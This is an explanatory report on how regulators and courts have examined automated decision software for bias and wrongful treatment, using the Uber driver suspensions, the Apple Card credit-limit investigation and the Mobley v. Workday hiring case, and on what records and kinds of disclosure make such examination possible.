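The figure of 126 drivers is incomplete because it covers only one year and leaves out everyone the software suspended for suspected fraud. The regulator hasn't published a total. It based the fine on Uber's size, and the amount was about 1.85% of worldwide turnover, according to *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (Rijo, 2026). The legal maximum is 4%.

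CNIL describes a "complete absence of human intervention" in the permanent removals, while Uber says that people always decided. Good records could settle this factual dispute. A log of who reviewed a case, when they opened it and what they looked at would support one account or the other. In the earlier Dutch lawsuit over fraud flags, Uber did name a review team, but the appeal court still thought the team's part was little more than symbolic.

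The regulator's finding concerns automation and notice. The regulator didn't find that Uber's software treated any group of drivers worse than another, and the published summaries don't describe a test for that. Such a test matters because an automated rule based on customer ratings can reproduce customers' prejudices. Suppose the software removes every driver whose average rating falls below 4.6 stars. Group A's averages centre on 4.80 and group B's on 4.77, because a few customers mark down drivers with foreign accents. If each group's averages follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1, the software removes about 23 of every 1,000 drivers in A and 45 of every 1,000 in B, even though it applies the same rule to everyone.

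The four-fifths rule would not detect this disparity, because about 98% of drivers in group A and 96% in group B keep their accounts, which gives an impact ratio of 0.98. When the harm is rare, an investigator has to compare how often each group suffers it, which here is about 2% for group A and 4% for group B.

To run that comparison on Uber's real drivers, she would need records of

- every active driver, including those the software never flagged,
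- each flag or suspension, with the rule, threshold and software version behind it,
- the individual ratings and trips that triggered it,
- how long the suspension lasted and whether a later check cleared the driver, and
- each driver's group, which Uber may well not hold, because EU law gives data on ethnicity special protection.

The 171 complainants could volunteer their ethnicity, but they all had a grievance, so they don't represent the drivers who kept working. An independent researcher could survey a random sample of all drivers and confidentially match their answers to Uber's records. To assess the fraud flags, staff would also have to check some trips that the software passed, as the Swedish benefits agency did with random claims.

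New York City also has two 2026 laws on the wrongful removal of ride-hailing drivers and delivery workers from platforms. DCWP planned rules for both that year, mainly to explain workers' rights and companies' obligations.

### The Apple Card investigation

The Apple Card case shows what a regulator can do when it has the records. In November 2019, David Heinemeier Hansson complained that his wife's credit limit was much lower than his, which led people on social media to accuse the card's issuer, Goldman Sachs, of sex bias. By Hansson's account, Apple's staff could tell the couple only that an algorithm had set her limit, and then raised it to match his without explaining why it had been lower.

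Goldman Sachs said that it didn't consider an applicant's sex, but that doesn't rule out bias. New York's Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers in the state, had the legal power to demand data on nearly 400,000 applicants. It also questioned the bank and looked into individual complaints.

Its report in March 2021 cleared the bank of unlawful discrimination, finding that men and women with similar credit characteristics generally got similar results. The bank could also explain the decisions people had complained about, using factors such as credit scores, debts, income and missed payments. Spouses who share their finances can get different credit limits, though many couples had assumed they would get the same one. For example, a wife who mostly uses a card in her husband's name may have much less credit history than he does, even if they file one tax return.

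The regulator could test the accusation because one bank, Goldman Sachs, had made all the decisions and kept the inputs and results in one place, including those for applicants it had refused. US law requires lenders to keep credit applications for 25 months, which covered every application because the card had launched in August 2019. Records like these also protect a company that has done nothing unlawful, since Goldman Sachs's denial alone would have convinced few of its critics.

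The investigation has limits. US law generally stops card issuers from asking applicants their sex, so anyone testing a card for bias usually has to guess it, often from first names, and may miss a small gap between men and women. The method also compares people with similar credit records. If women have thinner records because banks once lent mainly to their husbands, the comparison treats those records as a legitimate reason for different treatment. Lending law largely accepts this when the records help to predict repayment, but the regulator answered a narrower question than many of the people complaining had in mind. Outsiders can't repeat the analysis because the applicants' data remain confidential.

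### Mobley v. Workday

In 2024, the court hearing Derek Mobley's lawsuit against Workday ruled that a software vendor can be liable when employers delegate rejections to it. Mobley then asked the court to let other older applicants join his age discrimination claim, and Judge Rita Lin agreed in May 2025. The *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) sets out the allegations of four other plaintiffs over 40, who say they applied for hundreds of jobs through Workday and that employers rejected them almost every time without an interview.

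This was only the first of two steps, and the standard at that stage is lenient, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explains. After the two sides have exchanged evidence, the defendant can ask the court to break up the group. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that Lin saw the central issue as whether Workday's system disadvantages applicants over 40, and reasoned that common evidence could settle it however much weight each employer gave the recommendations. That reasoning is fair for the scores but less convincing for the harm, because older applicants lost nothing at an employer whose recruiters ignored the scores.

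Workday has since lost several legal arguments:

| Date | Workday's argument | Result |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | The federal age discrimination law doesn't let job applicants sue over unequal outcomes | Lin rejected it, as HR Dive reported |
| June 2026 | California's anti-discrimination law doesn't cover the claims | Lin let those claims proceed but dismissed other parts of the case |
| July 2026 | A higher court should review the ruling on the age law immediately | Lin refused |

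Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that the California claims survived because Workday allegedly designs and runs its screening tools there. Law360's case page, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, records the July refusal. The court has not yet decided whether the software discriminated, and will hear Workday's request to block the group action in March 2027.

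Much in the Workday case now depends on which applicants the software scored. The collective action covers people aged 40 or over who applied through Workday from 24 September 2020 onwards and "were denied employment recommendations", as quoted in Mealey's *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit*. Applicants can't know whether they fit this description, because employers don't tell people that software declined to recommend them. Wiggins Childs Pantazis Fisher & Goldfarb (2026), the law firm that publicised the case, gave people until 7 March 2026 to join, and more than 15,000 did. Workday now objects that almost none of them can show that its AI scored them.

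In July 2025 the judge ordered Workday to give the plaintiffs a list of customers that had switched on features from HiredScore, which Workday had bought the year before. The list narrows the search to certain employers, but an employer might have used a feature for only some jobs or only from a certain date. The applicant knows her age and where she applied. Workday may have the feature's settings and output, and the employer knows what its recruiter saw and did. The parties have to combine this information for each application before anyone can compare older and younger applicants whom the software scored. In May 2026, more than three years after Mobley sued, the plaintiffs were still seeking information from Workday, according to Law360.

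Court-ordered disclosure can't recover records that nobody kept. If the software's output for a 2021 application is gone, the plaintiffs would have to rerun the old version on the old CV, provided both still exist. Automatically labelling each rejection with the feature and the score would have cost the employers very little at the time and would have shown whether Workday's objection was correct.

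### Voluntary, self-assessed and compelled disclosure

| Kind of disclosure | Case | What outsiders learned | What they still couldn't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Goldman Sachs's denial of sex bias | The company's position | Whether it was true |
| Self-assessed | Local Law 144 | Ratios for some tools at a few dozen employers | Which silent employers use software |
| Self-assessed | New York layoff notices | That no employer blamed technology | Whether any of them should have |
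| Compelled by a regulator | Uber | That software alone had suspended drivers | Whether it treated groups differently |
| Compelled by a regulator | Apple Card | That similar men and women got similar results | Whether the credit factors themselves were fair |
| Compelled by a court | Workday | Which employers had switched on certain features | Which applicants the software scored, and how older ones fared |

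Voluntary statements were the least informative, because a company with biased tools could publish the same claims. Gerchick and colleagues found one vendor that said its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", but the public version of the audit didn't give the number of applicants in each group.

The compelled disclosures revealed facts that the companies had not offered or still dispute, but they were slow. The Apple Card investigation took about 16 months. The French drivers waited six years for the latest Uber fine, which is still under appeal, and Mobley has waited almost four years without a ruling on bias. Each case also needed an unusual complainant: a programmer with a large online following, 171 drivers backed by a human rights group, and a man who had applied for more than 100 jobs. Someone rejected once has little hope of starting such an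 investigation.

Self-assessment could give regulators leads in the meantime, but the New York experience suggests that the wording of the question matters. Whether a tool "substantially assists" a decision, or whether automation was a reason for a layoff, is a matter of judgement, so an employer can answer no in good faith. The question "Did software score, rank or filter these people?" is factual, so an employer that wrongly answered no would be lying, and its logs would show this.
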